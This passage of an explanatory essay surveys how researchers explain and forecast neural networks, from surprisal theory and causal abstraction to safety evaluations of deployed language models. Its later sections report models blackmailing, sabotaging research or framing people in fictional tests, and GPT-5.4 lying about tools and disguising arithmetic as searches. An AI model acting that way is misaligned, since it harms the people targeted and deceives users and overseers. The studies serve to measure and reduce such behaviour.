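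Earlier models had also done much worse on rare versions of a task, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview did about equally well on both versions, but some of the tests may have been too easy to show a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i". The model was then better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It scored 100 per cent on ordinary acronyms and 99.9 per cent on second-letter ones, but used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second-letter ones.

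These figures come from an early reasoning model, and we can't assume they hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. They matter here because of McCoy and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the improvement to training on reasoning and the remaining weakness to training on next-word prediction, which o1 probably also had. They conclude that an analysis must take every kind of training into account. That is sensible, but it makes the account harder to test. The account correctly predicts the direction of each effect, but not its size after a given mixture of training. It could fit both a model with a strong effect and a model with hardly any, unless someone can say in advance how much each kind of training counts, and o1's developer had not published the details of its training.

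Ku and colleagues treat this kind of analysis as one part of a larger programme to study language models at all of Marr's levels. They think a Bayesian ideal is useful even for a model that only roughly follows it, because the departures show what still needs an explanation at another level. For example, GPT-4's estimates of the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't often didn't add up to 1, as they should. When researchers asked it about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of middling probability. People make similar errors. Comparing the estimates with the ideal reveals these errors but doesn't explain why they take this form, so Ku and colleagues would next study the procedure that produces them. They treat the top level as a starting point, which is enough only where its predictions hold.

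### Whether a model's probabilities amount to a theory

Psychologists also use language models' probabilities to explain how people read, and in 2026 they argued over whether this gives a theory at Marr's computational level. *Surprisal theory* holds that a word takes more effort to process the less predictable it is. Its surprisal, in bits, is

surprisal = −log2(probability of the word in its context)

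A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Researchers usually take the probabilities from a language model and check whether the surprisals match reading times. Many have treated it as an advantage that surprisal theory doesn't depend on how the model, or the reader, arrives at a probability.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that a model's probabilities don't identify what is being computed or why. They compared three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, using about 3,000 unfinished sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were highly correlated (0.92). But the models differed when the researchers converted the activations at each layer into guesses about the next word. In Pythia, the words people had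 chosen became gradually more probable from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa their probabilities changed sharply just before the output. Many of the guesses from Pythia's early layers were not words.

A computational-level theory can allow for different procedures that reach the same answer, as Marr's cash register and the child with a pencil showed. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues have a stronger argument, which is that a researcher who tries dozens of models and keeps the one that best fits the reading times has chosen a particular procedure without explaining why a reader should compute those probabilities. Marr's top level is meant to provide that explanation.

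Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, thinks their argument proves too much, since the same objection would apply to any attempt to measure a computational-level theory. He also says they give no test for which models count as black boxes. But he agrees that surprisal theory is incomplete, for the mathematical reason that we can construct a language model to fit any pattern of reading difficulty we observe. Suppose only two words could come next, with difficulties of 1 and 3. We give each word a probability proportional to exp(−difficulty), which is 88 per cent for the first and 12 per cent for the second. Using natural logarithms, their surprisals are 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by 2, just as the difficulties do. If the difficulties were reversed, we would swap the probabilities. Surprisal theory therefore predicts nothing until we use something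 other than the reading data to choose the language model.

For about twenty years, researchers mostly chose the model that best predicted text. This made the theory testable, since better models of text should also predict reading times better. They did at first, but in 2023 Byung-Doo Oh and William Schuler found that beyond a certain size, larger transformers predicted reading times less well. Others have repeated the finding with several families of models. Some researchers reply that the middle layers of large models still match human reading, but Cotterell points out that this does not show that the best model of text is the best model of a reader. He wants the model to come from independent facts about people, such as the limits of their memory or their goals in reading, which amounts to asking for a rational analysis with the limits stated in advance.

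In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) doubt that even a well-chosen set of probabilities would be enough. They compare surprisal theory with a 1960s theory that a sentence is harder to understand the more grammatical transformations it takes to produce. That theory also linked one general measure of complexity to one general measure of difficulty, and it had some lasting successes, but too many cases didn't fit. Nair and Phillips argue that language models' probabilities don't separate words that are merely associated in meaning from words that a reader has reason to expect. The probabilities also match human responses poorly when a sentence swaps who did what to whom, or when it sounds acceptable at first but isn't.

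Nair and Phillips accept that the probabilities are useful estimates of overall difficulty. But they want models of the steps a reader takes, to explain how difficulty arises from moment to moment. They cite one based on *predictive coding*, in which each stage of processing predicts the activity of the stage below and passes up only the errors. This model predicted reading times about as well as language models of similar size, and its parts correspond to proposed steps in reading.

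These objections concern explanations of human readers, so they don't directly count against using a task to predict a neural network. But Cotterell's argument still applies, because with a free choice of priors and limits we could make almost any behaviour look rational. Wurgaft and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they derived both predictors from the task and measured complexity from files, leaving only three numbers to fit to 11 training runs at a time. The exception is the factor of five they added in the three labelling conditions after seeing the networks memorize when the formula predicted they wouldn't.

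## Inspecting the whole mechanism

Wurgaft and colleagues forecast networks' behaviour without reading their weights. We might expect to do even better with complete access to a system's parts. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this expectation in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a computer chip that engineers already understood.

The chip was the 6502, which powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical one powered an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how the transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They analysed the recordings as if the chip were a brain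 and the games were its behaviour.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were needed for two games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. Each of the 186 probably belongs to some simple circuit, such as an adder, that the other two games don't need while starting up, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. For the 386 transistors that only one or two games needed, the effect of the damage depended on which game was running, which is an interaction between the chip and its program.

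Other methods gave results that were just as easy to misread. Some transistors switched more often when the screen was at a particular brightness, though they had no direct part in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly detected that the instruction decoder affects the circuit that records the chip's status. It also detected a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed an influence that an engineer would expect.

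Jonas and Kording hoped for something like the account engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this organisation.

The wiring diagram made an exact simulation possible, and the simulation predicts what the chip will do even after damage. The transistors and the game's program would be enough for prediction alone. But a programmer can predict what a program will do from a list of the chip's instructions, without simulating any transistors. While the chip is working normally, the states of individual transistors are conditionally irrelevant to the result, given the program and the contents of the registers and memory. The methods failed to find this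 coarser description in terms of instructions, registers and memory.

Disabling one part at a time also misses parts that can stand in for each other. Suppose a signal gets through if either of two transistors works. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both blocks the signal. In the equation for two causes, b and c are zero and d is the whole effect. Neuro4ML, an online course, suggests disabling several elements at once for studies like this one. But 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, so it helps to know which pairs to try.

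Jonas and Kording suggest similar remedies themselves. An experimenter could make the chip run code that repeats one operation. Someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could look for it by feeding chosen numbers to part of the chip and checking whether the sums came out. Methods designed to find parts within parts might also help. Their results therefore count against a few standard methods, applied without a hypothesis while the chip started up three games, but don't show that full access is useless.

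Some neuroscientists reject the comparison between chips and brains. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Terrence Sejnowski, who calls it "provocative, but misleading". Brains contain far more redundancy than a chip, and they can respond differently to the same situation. Jonas and Kording accept many differences, but point out that most should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part of it. However, if neighbouring cells do similar jobs, averaging over a region could reveal more in a brain than it did in the chip.

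### Nervous systems with a known wiring diagram

Even a complete wiring diagram doesn't specify a network's task, so size is not the only obstacle to understanding it. In a trial of the *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* (2013), 20 participants with experience in neuroscience received the complete connections and activity of some simulated networks, and could run experiments on them. Almost none of them could work out what any network did. One participant came close for a network of seven neurons by studying the table of connections, but the same approach failed on the others. In another case, a participant identified a function that the designers had not deliberately built in.

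The best-known real example is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose adult hermaphrodites have 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of the connections between these neurons. A year earlier, Martin Chalfie and colleagues had used the wiring and a laser that killed chosen cells to identify the neurons that make a worm back away from a touch on the head or move forward after a touch on the tail. They knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, and they could test each proposed connection by killing a cell.

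The diagram has been much less useful by itself. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites the worm as a case in which mapping every neuron and connection was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces behaviour. One reason is that a wiring diagram leaves out the properties of the parts. For example, two neurons that each excite themselves through a loop would have the same diagram, even if activity dies away in one and grows in the other. If a neuron's activity at each step is 0.9 times its activity at the step before, about 12 per cent is left after 20 steps. If the multiple is 1.1, the activity grows nearly sevenfold.

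Neurons also influence each other without being wired together. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals did not spread as expected from the anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that this was partly because some neurons release chemicals that act beyond their synapses, the junctions shown in the wiring diagram.

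Models of the fruit fly have had more success. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They gave every neuron the same simple properties and used its predicted chemical transmitter to determine whether it excited or inhibited others. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also identified a circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. Wiring and transmitters alone thus predicted much about these responses. But the model did not include a body or hunger, so it could not predict how a fly's response to sugar changes after a meal.

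Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion. They did not know how the individual cells and synapses behave, so they estimated those properties through the training. The resulting activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Neither the wiring nor the task alone would have given these predictions. The researchers also had to know in advance what that part of the brain is for.

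This method won't always work. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied simulated networks that had identical connections but whose individual neurons had different properties. The networks' activity could often differ greatly despite the shared connections. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove the ambiguity, so a wiring diagram may be most useful when combined with some recordings.

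A few simulations also include a body and surroundings. In BAAIWorm, published in 2024, a model of the worm's nervous system controls a soft body in a three-dimensional environment, and the body's movements change what the nervous system senses next. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as real worms do, but its designers used recordings of neural activity as well as wiring to build it. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues described a detailed fly body that walks and flies realistically in simulation. They controlled it with an artificial network trained to imitate real flies, not with a fly's own wiring. Its success shows that the simulated body and physics are good enough to reproduce the movements, but it is little evidence of how a fly's brain produces them.

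### Testing whether a network follows a procedure

Researchers know the strength of every connection in an artificial neural network and can record or change any activation, so they don't have the problem of missing properties that troubles models of worms. They still have to find out which procedure, if any, the network carries out. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test a proposed answer. Researchers write down a simple procedure, match each of its intermediate values to part of the network's activations, and check whether matching changes to the two have matching effects.

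Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Perhaps it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. For the input (1, 2, 3), the procedure would store 3 and output 6. For (4, 5, 6), it would store 9 and output 15. Now suppose we run the procedure on (1, 2, 3) but replace its subtotal with the one from (4, 5, 6):

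output = (4 + 5) + 3 = 12

We then do the same to the network. We run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations from where we think the subtotal is stored, and paste them into the same place while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the network outputs 12, the prediction was correct.

One success is not enough. In this example each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so we would also get 12 if the network had stored the sum of the last two numbers, or of the first and third. Copying from (4, 0, 9) instead separates the possibilities:

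| What the network stores at that place | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| First number + second number | 7 |
| Second number + third number | 10 |
| First number + third number | 15 |
| All three added together | 13 |

Strictly, the procedure describes the network only if the outputs match for every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. Researchers usually test a sample of these pairs and report the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

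A swap can show whether the network uses a piece of information, not just whether the information can be read from its activations. A separate program may be able to work out the third number from some group of activations even though the rest of the network never uses it. Swapping those activations would then leave the output unchanged. The test also requires a procedure to predict the particular output that follows each swap. This is more demanding than the intervention Blank and colleagues used on subliminal learning, where adding a direction to a model's activations made it favour an animal.

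The matching part of the network may be a combination of several units' activations. For example, if one unit holds the subtotal plus twice the third number and another holds the subtotal minus twice the third number, their average is the subtotal, although neither unit holds it alone. Researchers therefore often train a program to search for a suitable linear combination of activations, and then swap only that combination.

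Real networks often pass such tests only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without errors. They could find each number separately up to the fourth of its 12 layers, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the procedure of adding the first two numbers and then the third fitted better than the other two-step procedures, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. But that procedure still gave many wrong predictions, so the network didn't move from one clear stage of the calculation to the next.

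Pîslar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 handles different inputs in different ways, so they combine several procedures, each covering some of the inputs. But if they require very accurate predictions, they have to leave more inputs without any intermediate step. A description that goes straight from the three numbers to the total is perfectly accurate, but it does not show how the network adds them.

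### When every network matches every procedure

The search for a match can also be too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any mapping at all between activations and intermediate values, almost any network matches almost any procedure for its task. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
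- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the procedure to fit into it in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Under the second condition, every input leaves its own distinct pattern of activations, so a mapping can treat the pattern as a code number for the input and look up whatever intermediate value the procedure requires. After a swap, the mapping must also produce activations that the rest of the network will turn into the output the procedure predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

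One roundabout way to add three numbers is to subtract the second from the first, then add the third and twice the second. This always gives the right total. The stored difference is −1 for both (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), so replacing the first input's difference with the second's should leave the output at 6. In ordinary addition, replacing the subtotal of two numbers in the same way should change the output to 12. With a suitable mapping for each procedure, the same network could pass both tests, and we would then not know from them which procedure it uses.

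Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The proposed procedure has two steps, identifying which person is giving and then naming the other. With a powerful non-linear mapping, all the swaps gave the predicted result even in untrained language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the results must have come mostly from the mapping. Linear mappings succeeded only as the network learned the task, which makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them.

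They call this a dilemma. A network may not store information linearly, so researchers who allow only linear mappings could miss a procedure the network uses. But allowing more complicated mappings makes a match easier to find and less informative, and nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a mapping may be.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this worry in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that on a loose enough definition of "carrying out a computation", ordinary physical objects carry out almost any computation. Many philosophers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causes and effects. The new theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if we can divide the system into parts however we like.

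Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They even grant that the network carries out the odd procedures in a minimal sense, because someone with the right mapping could use the procedure to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and rarely want to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

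Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. We might propose that the child first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. If the child was tested with shapes and faces, this procedure predicts success with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A mapping that works like a lookup table for the shapes and faces would predict nothing about arrows.

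The experiments with random language models support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. The perfect scores had held only for names used in training. The remedy is to test the theory on evidence that nobody used to connect it to the system. Cotterell proposed a similar remedy for surprisal theory, which can also fit any data if researchers are free to choose the language model afterwards.

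The drawback of this reply is that whether a procedure explains a network now depends on which new inputs we care about. For example, a mapping might carry over to new names but not to a new language. Researchers therefore have to state the range of inputs they mean, as with any claim that a description suffices. Geiger, Harding and Icard suspect that linear mappings often carry over because they use information in the same form as the network does. They leave open whether restricting mappings to linear ones will also suit other networks, or brains.

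### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a procedure found on familiar inputs is a good explanation, it should help predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict whether each answer from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right or wrong.

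In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found where the model stores the results of comparing the price with each bound when it answers familiar questions. For a new question, they copy the stored result into several questions that the model has already answered correctly. If the answers change as they should under the procedure, the model has probably dealt with the new question in its usual way, and its answer is more likely to be right. They compared this swap test with two simpler methods. One uses the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The other uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, here from the activations at the end of the question.

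We can score a method by how often it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The simpler methods did well on familiar inputs. In the task with two names, the model's own confidence scored 93.5 per cent and the swap test 99.9. On multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, confidence did slightly better, scoring 81 per cent against the swap test's 78.5.

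The methods differed more when the researchers changed details that should not affect the answer. The table gives the results for one such change to each of the five tasks. For confidence, it gives the best of the four versions they tried.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, different currency format | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| Choosing between two names, different language | 77% | 61% | 99.7% |
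| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 74% | 86% | 93% |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 77% | 69% | 81% |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 93% | 83% | 86% |

The swap test performed best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. In the table, its lead over the other two methods is largest on the price and name tasks, where researchers already had a clear account of the procedure. Multiple-choice questions about law and algebra have little in common except their format, so there was less of a shared mechanism to check.

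This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a network can reveal more than its outputs do. But the comparison is not quite even, because the swap test runs the model many times for each question, whereas confidence needs only one run. Huang and colleagues could have made it fairer by also asking each question in several ways and checking whether the answers agreed. The swap test also predicts only whether an answer will be right, and it can be used only after someone has found the mechanism.

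Passing a swap test does not guarantee good predictions, either. Huang and colleagues found places in the early layers where nearly all the swaps worked but the stored values hardly helped to predict mistakes. They suggest that the model computes those values easily whether or not it then answers correctly. If the mistakes arise later, checking an early step won't reveal them. To predict a network's behaviour, we need to examine the step that varies between success and failure.

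### Combining levels

Researchers who study the insides of networks often start with individual parts and hope to work up to behaviour. He and colleagues argue that these researchers, like neuroscientists, should work at all three of Marr's levels. Marr had warned that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying feathers without aerodynamics. Their own example is deception by a language model. At the computational level, we would ask what counts as a lie for such a system, and when lying would help it succeed at its task. At the algorithmic level, we would ask how the model represents what is true and combines that with whatever leads it to mislead. At the implementational level, we would look for the circuits involved.

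An answer at one level narrows the search at the others. Suppose behavioural tests showed that a model gave false answers only when a true one would lose it a game. We could then look for activations that track winning and losing. If we found that the model had no record of the truth on some subject, we would have to stop calling its false answers on that subject lies. He and colleagues think that most research on networks has concentrated on circuits and given too little attention to the computational level.

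They also make the stronger claim that leaving out any level gives an incomplete understanding. Even if that is true, a prediction may not need all three levels. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted outputs on familiar tasks without describing circuits, and Shiu and colleagues predicted feeding responses mainly from wiring. The case for combining levels is strongest when one level leaves several possibilities open, as the fly's wiring did until Lappalainen and colleagues added a task.

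Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), argues that the middle level most needs work. Kelly accepts that "pattern-matching engine", a phrase often used for language models, describes the training objective, but thinks it gives almost no information about the system that training produces. Similarly, describing a river as gravity acting on water is accurate but doesn't explain why the river branches as it does.

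Most of the evidence that networks contain mechanisms we can describe comes from small ones. Kelly cites a study of GPT-2 that traced its choice between two names to 26 *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. The heads fell into seven groups with different functions, and disabling them removed the network's ability to make the choice. Other heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. These heads appear quite suddenly during training, at about the time the network becomes much better at learning from its prompt.

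Kelly thinks that three common accounts of language models each leave a different gap. Treating them as predictors of text leaves out their internal organisation. Listing their circuits doesn't explain how the circuits work together, just as a list of parts doesn't explain an engine. Describing them as a new kind of thinker fits many of their successes, but doesn't identify the mechanism or easily explain why a small change of wording can make them fail. A better theory would have to do four things:

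- explain why learning to predict text produces such rich internal representations
- explain how small mechanisms combine to produce behaviour
- specify when a representation that exists inside the model actually affects its output
- explain why some abilities appear suddenly during training

Kelly proposes that language models compress the concepts and relations that people express in language, as well as the text itself. This reasonably answers the first requirement, since a model needs some way to represent the differences that matter if it is to predict varied text well. The proposal does much less to meet the other three, as Kelly largely admits. For example, we can't use it to predict which circuits a model will develop or which questions it will get wrong.

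The second requirement may be the hardest to meet. Kelly hopes for one account that connects training, internal organisation and behaviour. But even in GPT-2 trained on a task as simple as adding three numbers, Pîslar and colleagues could not find a single two-step procedure that fitted the middle layers. A theory of the middle level may have to list which procedure a network uses for which inputs, and that list could be long.

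## Observing and forecasting deployed language models

Most people who rely on a language model can't inspect its circuits, and even its developer has no complete list of the procedures it uses. They forecast what it will do mainly from what it has done before. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, and in 1936 Kurt Lewin summed up what a forecast has to take into account:

B = f(P, E)

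In Lewin's formula, behaviour (B) is some function of the person (P) and the environment (E). Lewin didn't specify the function, so the formula allows for interaction between the two but doesn't require it.

For a deployed language model, P is the trained model and E is the prompt, the tools and the task. Anything the model retains from its training data therefore belongs to P, whereas Simon would have counted a person's memories as part of the environment.

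In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality traits tell us little about what someone will do on a particular occasion. The correlation between a trait score and a single act was rarely above 0.3, which means that the trait accounted for at most about 9 per cent of the variation. Seymour Epstein and others replied that psychologists should try to predict averages instead. Suppose a trait accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in each act, and the rest is unrelated from one act to the next. Then

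correlation with the average of n acts = √(0.09n / (1 + 0.09(n − 1)))

This is 0.3 for one act but 0.84 for 25 acts, so both sides could be right. A measure of honesty might be nearly useless for predicting whether someone will return one lost wallet, but quite good for predicting how honestly they behave over a year.

An average can still hide a regular pattern. One child may get angry when other children tease him but not when an adult corrects him, and another may do the reverse. Their average anger could be the same, yet anyone who knew both the child and the situation could predict the outbursts. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda built a theory of personality around such interactions between person and situation. In other cases, the situation is nearly enough to predict what someone will do. For example, drivers mostly stop at a red light, whether they are cautious or reckless.

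### Ability and difficulty

The *item-response* models that psychologists use to design and score exams give f a definite form. In the simplest one,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Suppose language model A has an ability of 1, language model B has an ability of 3, and two tasks have difficulties of 1 and 4.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 5% |
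| Model B | 88% | 27% |

To forecast any of these figures, we need to know both the model and the task. Replacing A with B adds 38 percentage points on the easier task and 22 on the harder one, so model and task interact on the percentage scale. The interaction disappears if we use the logarithm of the odds of success, which equals ability minus difficulty, because B's advantage is then 2 on both tasks.

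The formula is restrictive because it implies that a model that does better on one task does better on every task, whereas one language model may know more chemistry and another may reason better. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the single difficulty with 18 scales of demand in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description of each level. OpenAI's model GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions.

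They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3. It answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly, but that average depends on which questions are in the test. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40 per cent but leave the model's ability at 4.3.

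Zhou and colleagues illustrate a forecast with four scales. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, we would expect the model to fail, because its second ability is below the question's demand. Its high third ability doesn't make up for this.

To make their forecasts, they trained a small classifier for each language model, using a question's demand levels and how hard its answer was to guess. On familiar kinds of task, these classifiers separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which included specially trained language models, and their probabilities were considerably more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks absent from their training data, the classifiers did substantially better than the best alternative. A sufficient description has to transfer to new tasks in this way. The classifiers needed thousands of a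 model's earlier answers but no information about its weights.

The ratings seem reasonably sound. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on. But the questions cover a narrower range of situations than you might expect from their number. They were all in text, most had definite answers, and few required understanding other people or reasoning about space. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, but this doesn't extend the forecasts to long tasks with tools.

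### Personality questionnaires for models

An ability score helps us predict whether a model can do something, but users also want to know what it tends to do, such as whether it will flatter them. Psychologists often begin studying people's tendencies by asking them about themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models two questionnaires written for people, one on five broad traits such as agreeableness and one on self-regulation.

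They then gave the models text versions of psychological experiments. In one, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. In another, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5 per cent significant at the usual threshold, so the answers may contain some information about behaviour. But only 52 per cent of the significant links were in the direction that psychologists find in people, and guessing would give 50. A forecaster who interpreted the answers as if a person had given them would therefore get the direction wrong almost half the time.

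Han and colleagues also instructed models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to the user changed only slightly, and this effect depended on the wording of the instruction. Telling models to show self-control similarly changed how they described themselves without significantly changing how many risks they took.

Epstein's reply to Mischel doesn't fully answer these results, but it does suggest a better experiment. The researchers ran each task 27 times per model, which averages out only the randomness in a model's answers to that task. To detect a weak general trait, they would have to average over many different situations. Larger models matched the human pattern somewhat more often, though only the largest Qwen model, at 82 per cent, was clearly above chance. The study included no models trained to reason at length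 before answering, so its figures may not hold for late-2026 models.

### Training that carries over to new situations

Developers can test behaviour directly instead of asking about it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Such a score helps with forecasting only if it carries over to situations outside the tests.

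Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. They put the model in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22 per cent of trials. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples, with the size of each set measured in tokens.

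| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. This is surprising because in its training examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the tests the model acts by itself with tools.

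Two copies of a model with nearly the same test score could therefore behave differently elsewhere, depending on how they reached that score. Tang and colleagues found a similar effect in teacher models that gave the same answers about animals but affected their students differently. A forecaster who knows only the score is missing information about the model's past environment.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct conduct. When preparing the advice, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour on the tests rose to 19 per cent. The quality of the answers clearly matters, but rewriting may have changed more than the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate what carried over to the tests.

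The original model also misbehaved more in tests where the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model then treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. If so, its earlier safety training was partly tied to the Claude character, and a detail of the situation, such as the AI's name, determined how much of that training took effect.

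### Replaying real conversations

A developer can run a new model in situations that users have already created instead of building tests. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI described this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next response, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

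They compared the replay's forecasts, which came from running the new model in typical situations, with two simpler ones. One assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The other used the new model's results on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, without accounting for how rare such prompts are in ordinary use.

Over three releases, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts were right in seven. Three of their six failures concerned extremist content, which the prompts never elicited, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the prompts were right in seven of ten, still worse than the replay but by a smaller margin.

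For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled their forecasts before looking at what happened after release. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across all 20 kinds, the replay was on average no more accurate than assuming no change. It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which cases those will be. A developer would probably want both forecasts, relying on the replay mainly for signs of a large change.

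The largest error was 21-fold and concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real service, such as how the tools responded. They found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates but sometimes didn't. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a faithful copy of the service. The software around a model can therefore substantially change how often it misbehaves, even in nearly the same conversation.

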